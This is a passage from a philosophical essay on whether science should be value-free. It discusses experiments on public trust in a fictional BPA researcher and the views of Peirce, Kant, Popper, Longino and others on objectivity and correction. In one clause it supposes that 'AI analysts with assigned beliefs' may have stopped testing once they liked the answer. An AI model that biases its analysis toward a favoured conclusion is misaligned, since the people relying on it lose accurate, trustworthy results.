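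The second and third steps are about what people believe and whom they trust, so polls and experiments can test them. But these methods can't show whether people are right. Stegenga, in *Bias in science can and must be exposed*, connects the ideal with what makes science objective and hence trustworthy, which is a claim about whether science deserves trust. Even if surveys found that the public trusts scientists who use their values, that wouldn't show that those scientists draw good conclusions.

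Other philosophers think that trust counts against the value-free ideal. In *The importance of values for science* (2023), Branch describes the worry that the public would have no reason to trust a value-laden science, but argues that the ideal hinders a fuller kind of trust that takes account of how science affects people's welfare. For example, a mother who wants to know whether a plastic bottle is safe for her baby needs scientists to be honest and competent. She may also want to know that they considered missing a real danger worse than raising a false alarm.

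### Dr Spence's last slide

The best-known test also concerned plastic bottles. Bisphenol A (BPA) is a chemical in some plastics that may interfere with hormones, and scientists have disagreed about whether it harms people. In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) asked 494 Americans to read about a fictional BPA researcher, Dr Riley Spence, and showed them the last slide of a talk by Spence. On the slide, Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. In some versions Spence also named economic growth or public health as a top national priority, and in others Spence mentioned no values. The participants then rated Spence on several seven-point scales.

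In a second experiment, with 482 other people, Spence recommended either stricter or looser regulation of BPA. These were the average effects on trust, in points:

| | Spence assesses the science | Spence recommends a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Puts economic growth first (compared with no stated values) | −0.89 | −1.05 |
| Puts public health first (compared with no stated values) | −0.46 | −0.27 (not significant) |
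| Finds harm, or wants stricter rules (compared with the opposite) | +1.33 | +1.46 |

This seems to support the argument from trust, since stating values never significantly raised trust in any group. But some of the lost trust may have been reasonable. In the first experiment, participants who put public health first trusted Spence 0.92 points less if Spence shared their priority and found that BPA was harmful. If Spence shared their priority and found BPA harmless, the loss was 0.19 points, which wasn't significant. People often, and sensibly, find a conclusion more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests or values. For example, a tobacco company's admission that smoking causes cancer is more convincing than the same statement from an anti-smoking campaigner. However, these comparisons came from groups of 90 to 165 people, each split between three versions of the slide,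 and Elliott and colleagues asked for someone to repeat the study.

Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the 2017 study with 988 American adults, using the same slides and a better-tested scale of trustworthiness. Stating values lowered the average rating by only 0.12 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 0.28 to a gain of 0.04. When they analysed the 2017 data in the same way, the loss was 0.52. If the true effect were the same in both studies, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 100, so something probably differed between them. Hicks and Lobato suggest that the pandemic had made people used to scientists who talk about protecting public health. The two studies also recruited people through different websites and used different scales.

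The average loss was small, but the difference between the two stated values was larger. Spence's average rating was about 5.3 after putting public health first, 5.05 after stating no values, and 4.6 after putting economic growth first. So people in this study objected to a scientist who put growth first, not to a scientist with values as such. Even participants who put growth first themselves rated the public-health Spence about half a point higher than the pro-growth Spence. Perhaps they thought caring about health is part of the job for someone who studies whether chemicals are safe.

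This also casts doubt on a 2017 finding that people are more forgiving of scientists who share their values. Most participants in both studies put public health first, so a scientist who shared a participant's values usually did too. When Hicks and Lobato controlled for which value Spence had stated, whether participants shared it made no significant difference in either dataset.

In both studies, Spence's conclusion mattered more than the statement of values. Participants in the replication rated Spence a full point lower for finding BPA harmless than for finding it harmful, a difference about eight times the average effect of stating values. A scientist with no values at all would face the same penalty for finding BPA harmless. Following the value-free ideal therefore can't guarantee trust, because people also judge scientists by what they find.

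Hicks and Lobato's sample had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, and it probably missed many of the people who distrust science most. They also point out that John and other critics of openness have mostly written about climate change, which divides Americans far more than BPA does. Openness could therefore be harmful in disputes about climate change even if it is harmless in disputes about BPA.

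A more basic problem is that the slide doesn't directly test the argument from trust. Spence said that public health or growth should be a national priority, and then that the evidence showed harm or no harm, but never that the priority had affected the conclusion. A scientist who strictly followed the value-free ideal could have shown the same slide. In a direct test, Spence would say something like "I treated the doubtful results as signs of harm, because missing a real danger would be worse". People might react to that quite differently.

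### Whether the public expects science to be value-free

Those experiments tested the third step of the argument. To study the second, Hicks and Lobato worked with other colleagues on a questionnaire about the role people think values should have in science. *Developing Measures of Public Perceptions of Values in Science* reports that, among American adults, belief in the value-free ideal was not correlated with general trust in science.

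The absence of a correlation between trusting science and believing that it ought to be value-free doesn't show that the ideal is irrelevant to trust. Suppose half of those who believe in the ideal think scientists live up to it and rate their trust at 6 out of 7, while the other half think scientists don't and rate their trust at 4. If people who reject the ideal average 5, as the believers do, there will be no correlation, even though the ideal matters a great deal to everyone who believes in it.

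A better test would also ask people whether they think scientists keep their values out of their work. Lab Manager's *Less than Half the US Public Believes That Scientists Can Overcome Human Biases* reports that only 42 per cent of Americans surveyed in February 2023 said scientists can generally overcome their human and political biases. Yet Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in 68 countries and found that the public in most of them trusts scientists. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but together they suggest that many people trust scientists without thinking them unbiased.

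Cologna and colleagues also found that people who thought scientists put too much effort into defence and military technology trusted them less. The value-free ideal doesn't address that complaint, since it leaves the choice of topic open. The survey can't show whether people lose trust in scientists because they work on weapons, or whether people who already distrust scientists are quicker to assume that they do.

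## The reply that objectivity assumes a coherent reality and correctable beliefs

People can sensibly trust scientists they think are biased, as many in those surveys seem to, if they expect other scientists to catch the mistakes. Some defenders of objectivity also argue that even critics who accuse scientists of bias have to assume that there is a truth about the matter and some way to find out who is mistaken.

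Hoyningen-Huene describes the kind of bias in question. Of the 10,000 people at a demonstration, 100 riot. A reporter writes about the rioters at length and hardly mentions anyone else, so readers conclude that the demonstration was fairly violent. Every sentence may be true, but the report isn't objective, because its selection of facts is one-sided. The defenders' argument concerns what people must believe in order to make this complaint:

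1. A selection of true facts distorts something only if it gives people a false impression of it.
2. An impression can be false only if there is a way things really are.
3. Nobody is in a position to call it false without some way of finding out how things are.
4. So anyone who complains that values have distorted an inquiry assumes that there is a reality to distort, and that people can correct their beliefs about it.

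The argument is against the claim that values defeat objectivity, not the claims that values select facts and affect inference. When Sally Slocum asked what women had been doing while men supposedly evolved by hunting, she assumed that women had been doing something, whatever anthropologists believed.

A critic could drop the charge of distortion and say only that she would have chosen other facts, but that gives the reporter no reason to change the report. She could also legitimately adopt the defenders' standards for the sake of argument and show that science fails to meet them, as a lawyer can show that a witness's story contradicts itself without having a story of her own. But this doesn't support any rival account of what women were doing, and most critics want to offer one.

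### Peirce and the hypothesis of real things

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave a classic version of the reply in *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), where he compared four ways of settling beliefs. In the method of tenacity, a person clings to what he already believes. In the method of authority, the state decides what everyone will think and punishes dissent. In the *a priori* method, people talk freely and adopt whatever seems agreeable to reason. In the method of science, they let their beliefs depend on something their thinking can't affect.

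Peirce thought disagreement undermines the first three methods. The stubborn man meets people whose opinions seem as good as his own. Some of the state's subjects learn that other countries and centuries taught something else, and realise that they hold their beliefs only by accident of birth. Peirce considered free discussion more respectable, but thought it turned inquiry into something like the development of taste, which follows fashion. Science rests on the hypothesis that there are real things whose characters don't depend on anyone's opinion of them. On this hypothesis, these things affect our senses in regular ways, so anyone with enough experience who reasons about it enough will reach the same true conclusion.

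He saw that he would be arguing in a circle if he used the method of science to prove the hypothesis that supports it. He offered four other reasons for accepting the hypothesis:

- Using the method doesn't lead people to doubt it, as using the others does.
- People are dissatisfied when two beliefs conflict, so they must already suppose that there is one thing for the beliefs to represent.
- Everybody uses the method about a great many things, and stops only when they don't know how to apply it.
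- The method has had wonderful success in settling opinion.

These arguments explain why people believe in real things better than they justify the belief. A couple may be dissatisfied when they disagree about wallpaper simply because they want to agree, and neither has to suppose that one pattern is better regardless of what anyone thinks. Success in settling opinion doesn't prove much either, since Peirce himself remarked that a general massacre of dissenters had been a very effective way to settle it.

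He argued more convincingly that only the method of science can go wrong by its own standards. A man who protects his beliefs by refusing to read newspapers can't be practising tenacity badly, because the method requires only what he thinks it requires. A scientist, however, can follow her rules and then discover by further investigation that they were bad. For example, the anthropologists who kept only societies with explicit descriptions of hunting followed their rule, but other anthropologists could still show what was wrong with it.

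### Kant and the search for unity

Peirce's hypothesis implies that each question has a true answer, but not that all the answers fit together in one system. Immanuel Kant had discussed that further idea, which he called systematic unity, in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He thought that reason requires inquirers to look for what different kinds of thing have in common and for differences within each kind, and to expect a gradual transition from one kind to the next. For example, chemists of his time had reduced all salts to acids and alkalis, and were trying to treat even these as varieties of one basic material.

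Kant called these principles *regulative*, meaning that they guide inquiry without describing what inquirers will find. He compared the unity that inquirers aim at to the place behind a mirror where an object seems to be. Nothing is there, but people need the illusion to see what is behind them.

Kant also made a stronger claim, that without the search for unity people would have no adequate mark of truth in what they learn from experience. This is plausible. For example, if a thermometer reads 40°C in a room where a glass of water is freezing, only someone who expects the two facts to fit together will notice that something is wrong. Scholars still disagree about whether Kant thought we need only search for unity or must also assume that nature contains it.

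### Popper and the decision to listen

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper defended what he called critical rationalism, which asks for an attitude more than a view of nature. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, quotes Popper's description of it, which begins "I may be wrong and you may be right" and adds that by an effort we may both get nearer to the truth. This assumes that there is a truth, but it doesn't require anyone to be sure of having found it. *Facts, Standards and Truth* (2013), a guide to an essay that Popper added to the book in 1962, explains that he thought people could aim at truth without a test for it. Similarly, a walker looking for the highest point on a foggy moor can tell that she has just gone downhill, even if she can never be certain that she has reached the top.

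Popper thought that people can also discuss standards critically, but that adopting a standard differs in an important way from adopting a hypothesis. A council creates a lower speed limit by adopting it, but it can't make slower traffic prevent injuries by adopting the hypothesis that it does.

Popper argued that uncritical rationalism, the principle of accepting nothing that argument or experience can't support, must be rejected by its own standard. Argument and experience can't support the principle, because they persuade only people who have already decided to take them seriously. He acknowledged that his own position therefore rested on an "irrational faith in reason", and that choosing it was a moral decision.

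Arguments can still help people decide by showing them what they are choosing. Matt (2010), in *Karl Popper on moral decision making*, reproduces a passage in which Popper discusses Bernard Shaw's play *Saint Joan*. A chaplain stubbornly demands Joan's death, then breaks down when he sees her at the stake, because he hadn't known what he was asking for. Other characters knew exactly what they were asking for, went ahead and never regretted it. Popper concluded that seeing the consequences clearly keeps people from deciding blindly but doesn't determine what they decide.

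Popper chose argument because people who put emotion above it tend to divide humanity into friends and enemies and end up settling disputes by violence, whereas someone who admits that he could be wrong has a reason to hear everybody out. Boyer (2023), in *Love, Compassion and Reason in The Open Society and Its Enemies*, thinks that because Popper had these reasons, he didn't need to call the choice irrational, since it isn't like tossing a coin. Popper's student William Bartley tried to defend rationalism without the leap of faith. Bartley's rationalist holds every belief open to criticism, including the belief in criticism, and doesn't claim to have proved any of them. That removes the inconsistency, but it won't persuade someone who doesn't care about criticism. As Popper wrote in 1962, arguments can't force anybody to take arguments seriously.

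### Longino's four norms

A willingness to admit mistakes isn't much use to a scientist if everybody she knows makes the same ones. Helen Longino therefore treats objectivity as a property of communities. Elliott and Richards describe her view that scientists should submit their assumptions to "transformative criticism" from people with diverse perspectives. In *Science as Social Knowledge* and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she set out four norms that a community has to meet for such criticism to work:

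1. There must be recognised venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences, and the community must value criticism about as highly as original research.
2. There must be uptake, which means that members respond to criticism and that the community's beliefs change over time because of it. Tolerating dissenters while ignoring them isn't enough.
3. There must be some shared standards, such as accuracy, so that critics can appeal to something that the people they criticise already accept. The standards are open to criticism too.
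4. There must be tempered equality of intellectual authority. Members may give more weight to expertise, but they mustn't accept a view because its supporters are powerful, or dismiss one because of the speaker's sex, race or politics.

Soviet genetics after 1948 clearly failed to allow beliefs to be corrected, since Lysenko's critics had nowhere to publish and the Communist Party had decided who was right. The immigration experiment was more open to correction. In Auspurg and Brüderl's rebuttal of Borjas and Breznau, the two sides argued in public about the same 71 teams and appealed to rules of statistics that don't depend on anyone's view of immigration. Neither side has persuaded the other, but uptake is about what the whole field comes to believe, and that can take years.

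Longino's argument for the requirement of equality is about knowledge, although she surely also has moral reasons to welcome it. A community that ignores some of its members loses their criticisms. The same reasoning would require a department full of feminists to seek out critics who aren't feminists, which some feminist philosophers find hard to accept. It doesn't require geologists to engage with a flat-earther who won't count any measurement against his belief, because he shares too few of their standards to offer useful criticism.

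A community could meet all four of Longino's norms and still be wrong. Hoyningen-Huene points out that agreement indicates objectivity but doesn't guarantee it, because a group can share a bias. The norms make it more likely that someone will notice the bias, but how much more likely is a factual question that would need studies of real communities to answer.

### Acting as if science should be value-free

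Menon and Stegenga consider the same history as Longino but recommend nearly the opposite. She wants more and different values in science, while they want scientists to do all they can to resist the influence of values on reasoning. They agree with her that pretending science is already value-free protects whichever values are dominant. But they compare the achievements of feminist primatologists to fighting fire with fire. In their view, the new values exposed an old bias, and science improved because that bias was removed.

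Menon and Stegenga propose that scientists should act as if science *should be* value-free. Their proposal relies on the fact that a goal can be worth pursuing even if it isn't worth reaching. A completely value-free science might cost too much, require unethical experiments or produce conclusions too hedged to be useful. They imagine a traveller looking for treasure in a featureless desert. She knows only that a friend buried it at the closest point anyone can reach to a giant red rock. She can't reach the rock because it lies beyond a crevasse, and she wouldn't want to because it is teeming with snakes. Yet the best way to find the treasure is to walk towards the rock until she can get no closer.

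The treasure is the state with the fewest bifurcation points that money, ethics and usefulness allow. Scientists can't aim at it directly because nobody can recognise it in advance, and it changes as methods improve. Before Fisher introduced random assignment, some of the biases it removes were hard even to imagine.

The two regulators whose thresholds were 10 and 90 per cent disagreed about a chemical with a 20 per cent chance of being toxic. If scientists run more tests and the probability drops to 3 per cent or rises to 95, the regulators will agree, although their values haven't changed. If more tests would cost too much, the scientists can report the 20 per cent and leave the decision to the regulators.

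Deciding when tests cost too much seems to require a value judgement. Menon and Stegenga reply that this is a constraint on how scientists pursue their goal, just as a sprinter tries to run as fast as she can without doping. The decision affects how much evidence scientists have, but not what they conclude from it. This reply works if scientists fix the budget beforehand, but less well if they stop testing when they like the answer, as the AI analysts with assigned beliefs may have done.

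The desert story may also make progress look steadier than it is. Suppose women hunt in 75 of 100 societies, but ethnographers tended to overlook this and recorded it in only 60. Researchers who hope to find women hunting then read the doubtful passages generously and arrive at 75. If they are persuaded to read more strictly, the count drops to 60, and removing the influence of a value has made the result less accurate. Menon and Stegenga would want to remove the ethnographers' bias too, but the old notes may be the only evidence left. The researchers would then at least know that the notes have a gap, instead of hiding it with a second error.

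Elliott and Richards report that some philosophers would rather discuss how to manage values than keep discussing the value-free ideal. Longino and her opponents do give similar practical advice, since they all want critics with different values to look for hidden assumptions. But they disagree about values that remain after this criticism. Menon and Stegenga think such a value should be removed as soon as anyone finds out how, while Longino thinks it may be a normal part of good science.

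### Whether correction needs one coherent world

None of this proves that reality is coherent. Even if inquirers must assume that it is, they may be wrong, just as a man who searches the house for his keys has to hope that they are there but may not find them. In later writings, Peirce himself described the belief that inquiry will reach an answer as a hope.

Two philosophers deny that the world is unified in the way Kant told inquirers to expect. Nancy Cartwright, in *The Dappled World* (1999), argues that scientific laws form a patchwork, each holding only in suitable circumstances. She borrows Neurath's example of a banknote blown across St Stephen's Square in Vienna. Mechanics provides no model that predicts where the note will land. Many physicists believe the laws of mechanics still govern the note, but Cartwright thinks success in the laboratory doesn't justify this belief.

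In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), Dupré argues that there are many correct ways to sort things into kinds. Botanists of the time put garlic and onions in the lily family, while cooks and florists sort the same plants differently, and each scheme is based on real differences.

Yet both views leave plenty of room for mistakes. If the banknote lands on the cathedral steps, anyone who says it landed in the Danube is wrong. A florist who sells garlic bulbs as tulips will get complaints from her customers. Correction needs only local constraint, which means that the world can turn out to differ from what people say about the matter in hand. To catch the faulty thermometer, someone has to expect two facts about one room to fit together, but she needn't expect economics to fit with quantum physics.

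Hoyningen-Huene gives a further reason to think that the reply doesn't need a complete picture of reality. In everyday life, "there are two green sweaters in the cupboard" is an objective report if the sweaters are there and green. A physicist studying surfaces may say that they have no colours, only patterns of absorption and reflection. A Kantian may add that space and time are partly our contribution. Both can still tell an accurate report from a distorted one, just as people do in everyday life. The argument from distortion therefore supports the existence of something independent of the reporter's opinions, but leaves open what that something ultimately is.

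Scientists still have reason to look for wider unity. In the 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated from the earth's loss of heat that it was probably no more than a few hundred million years old, while many geologists and biologists thought it had to be much older. If everyone had expected a patchwork, they might have let both views stand. Instead, they took the conflict as a sign that somebody had made a mistake. It was Kelvin, who had wrongly assumed that heat moves through the earth's interior only by conduction. Looking for unity will sometimes waste scientists' time, but they are unlikely to find it otherwise.

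A harder objection is that people who disagree may be unable to check even local facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the sociologist Harry Collins's "experimenter's regress". In the 1970s, physicists argued over whether anybody had detected gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. They needed a working detector to get correct results, but they had to know which results were correct to tell whether the detector worked. Collins thought that careers, interests and expectations about future work bring such circles to an end. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin answered that physicists can break the circle with reasoned checks, such as calibration.

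Later events favour Franklin. In 2010 a few members of the teams running the LIGO and Virgo detectors secretly introduced a fake signal, and their colleagues found it. LIGO detected its first real gravitational wave in 2015. Collins could say that physicists had to judge whether the fake signal was enough like a real one. But in August 2017 the detectors recorded two dense stars colliding, and a satellite independently picked up a burst of gamma rays less than two seconds later, a match that would be hard to explain by anyone's career interests.

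### Whether the wish to be corrected is a value

A critic can point out that this defence of objectivity ultimately depends on a value. Peirce wrote that a person should choose the method of science because he wants his opinions to agree with the facts, and called this one of the ruling decisions of a person's life. Popper called his own choice of reason a moral decision. Cornelissen follows the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas in arguing that Popper needs a broader idea of reason than his philosophy of science allows, and that without one this choice risks becoming arbitrary.

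This is a good point against pure-fact rationalism, because no collection of facts can make a person care about facts. It is a much weaker objection to the value-free ideal, which has always allowed epistemic values, including the most basic one, wanting true beliefs. A person can want true beliefs for moral reasons without letting moral values affect her inferences. A court interpreter may think it wicked to mistranslate a witness, but she can't use that belief to work out what the witness's words mean.

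The critic has therefore shown that inquiry needs a value, but people who share few other values can share this one. The neighbours who disagree about the speed limit both want an accurate count of injuries. Values pass Anderson's test for legitimacy as long as they allow the evidence to go against them, and Uygun Tunç and Tunç observe that researchers apply the same error standards to feminist and conservative hypotheses. If a conclusion depends only on a value that both sides hold, neither side can dismiss it as the other's politics.

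People hold this value to different degrees, and give it up when it works against their interests. Someone who doesn't care at all whether his beliefs are true has made no mistake in logic. But such people are rare. As Peirce observed, everyone uses the method of science about many things. For example, a company that suppresses a study of its product's dangers still wants accurate sales figures.

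### Truth as whatever helps people survive

Some people have suggested that values determine what truth is, as well as which truths people look for. The American author and neuroscientist Sam Harris (2017) described a two-hour argument on his podcast with the Canadian psychologist Jordan Peterson. According to Harris, Peterson seemed to think that a set of beliefs is true if people can hold it and survive, and false if holding it kills them. Harris couldn't quite believe that Peterson meant it.

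Harmful truths are a serious difficulty for this view. Suppose physicists work out how to build a hydrogen bomb, and a war then kills everybody. Their physics was false by the test of survival. But the bombs went off because the physics was right, and if the physicists had been mistaken, everyone would have lived. Useful falsehoods pose the opposite problem. Villagers who think a swamp is haunted may stay away and avoid malaria, but their belief is still false. Harris adds that disease-bearing insects wouldn't understand the cosmos better than humans just because they had wiped us out.

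A related but more sensible claim is that some knowledge is too dangerous to pursue or act on. This claim concerns selection and policy, and it relies on the ordinary idea of truth, since the warning is worth heeding only if the bomb really would kill people. The survival test also relies on that idea, because anyone applying the test has to find out whether a belief helps people survive. If "this belief helps people survive" is itself true only when believing that claim helps people survive, they will have to check that too, and so on without end.

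Harris accepts that science depends on values such as consistency and respect for evidence. He concludes that Hume's gap between *is* and *ought* is misleading, because we can't get to an "is" without first obeying some "oughts". For example, someone who wants to know the cause of an illness ought to look for whatever regularly occurs with it. But that "ought" applies only to people who want to know the cause. Even a poisoner could follow it, because it doesn't determine what people should do once they know the cause.
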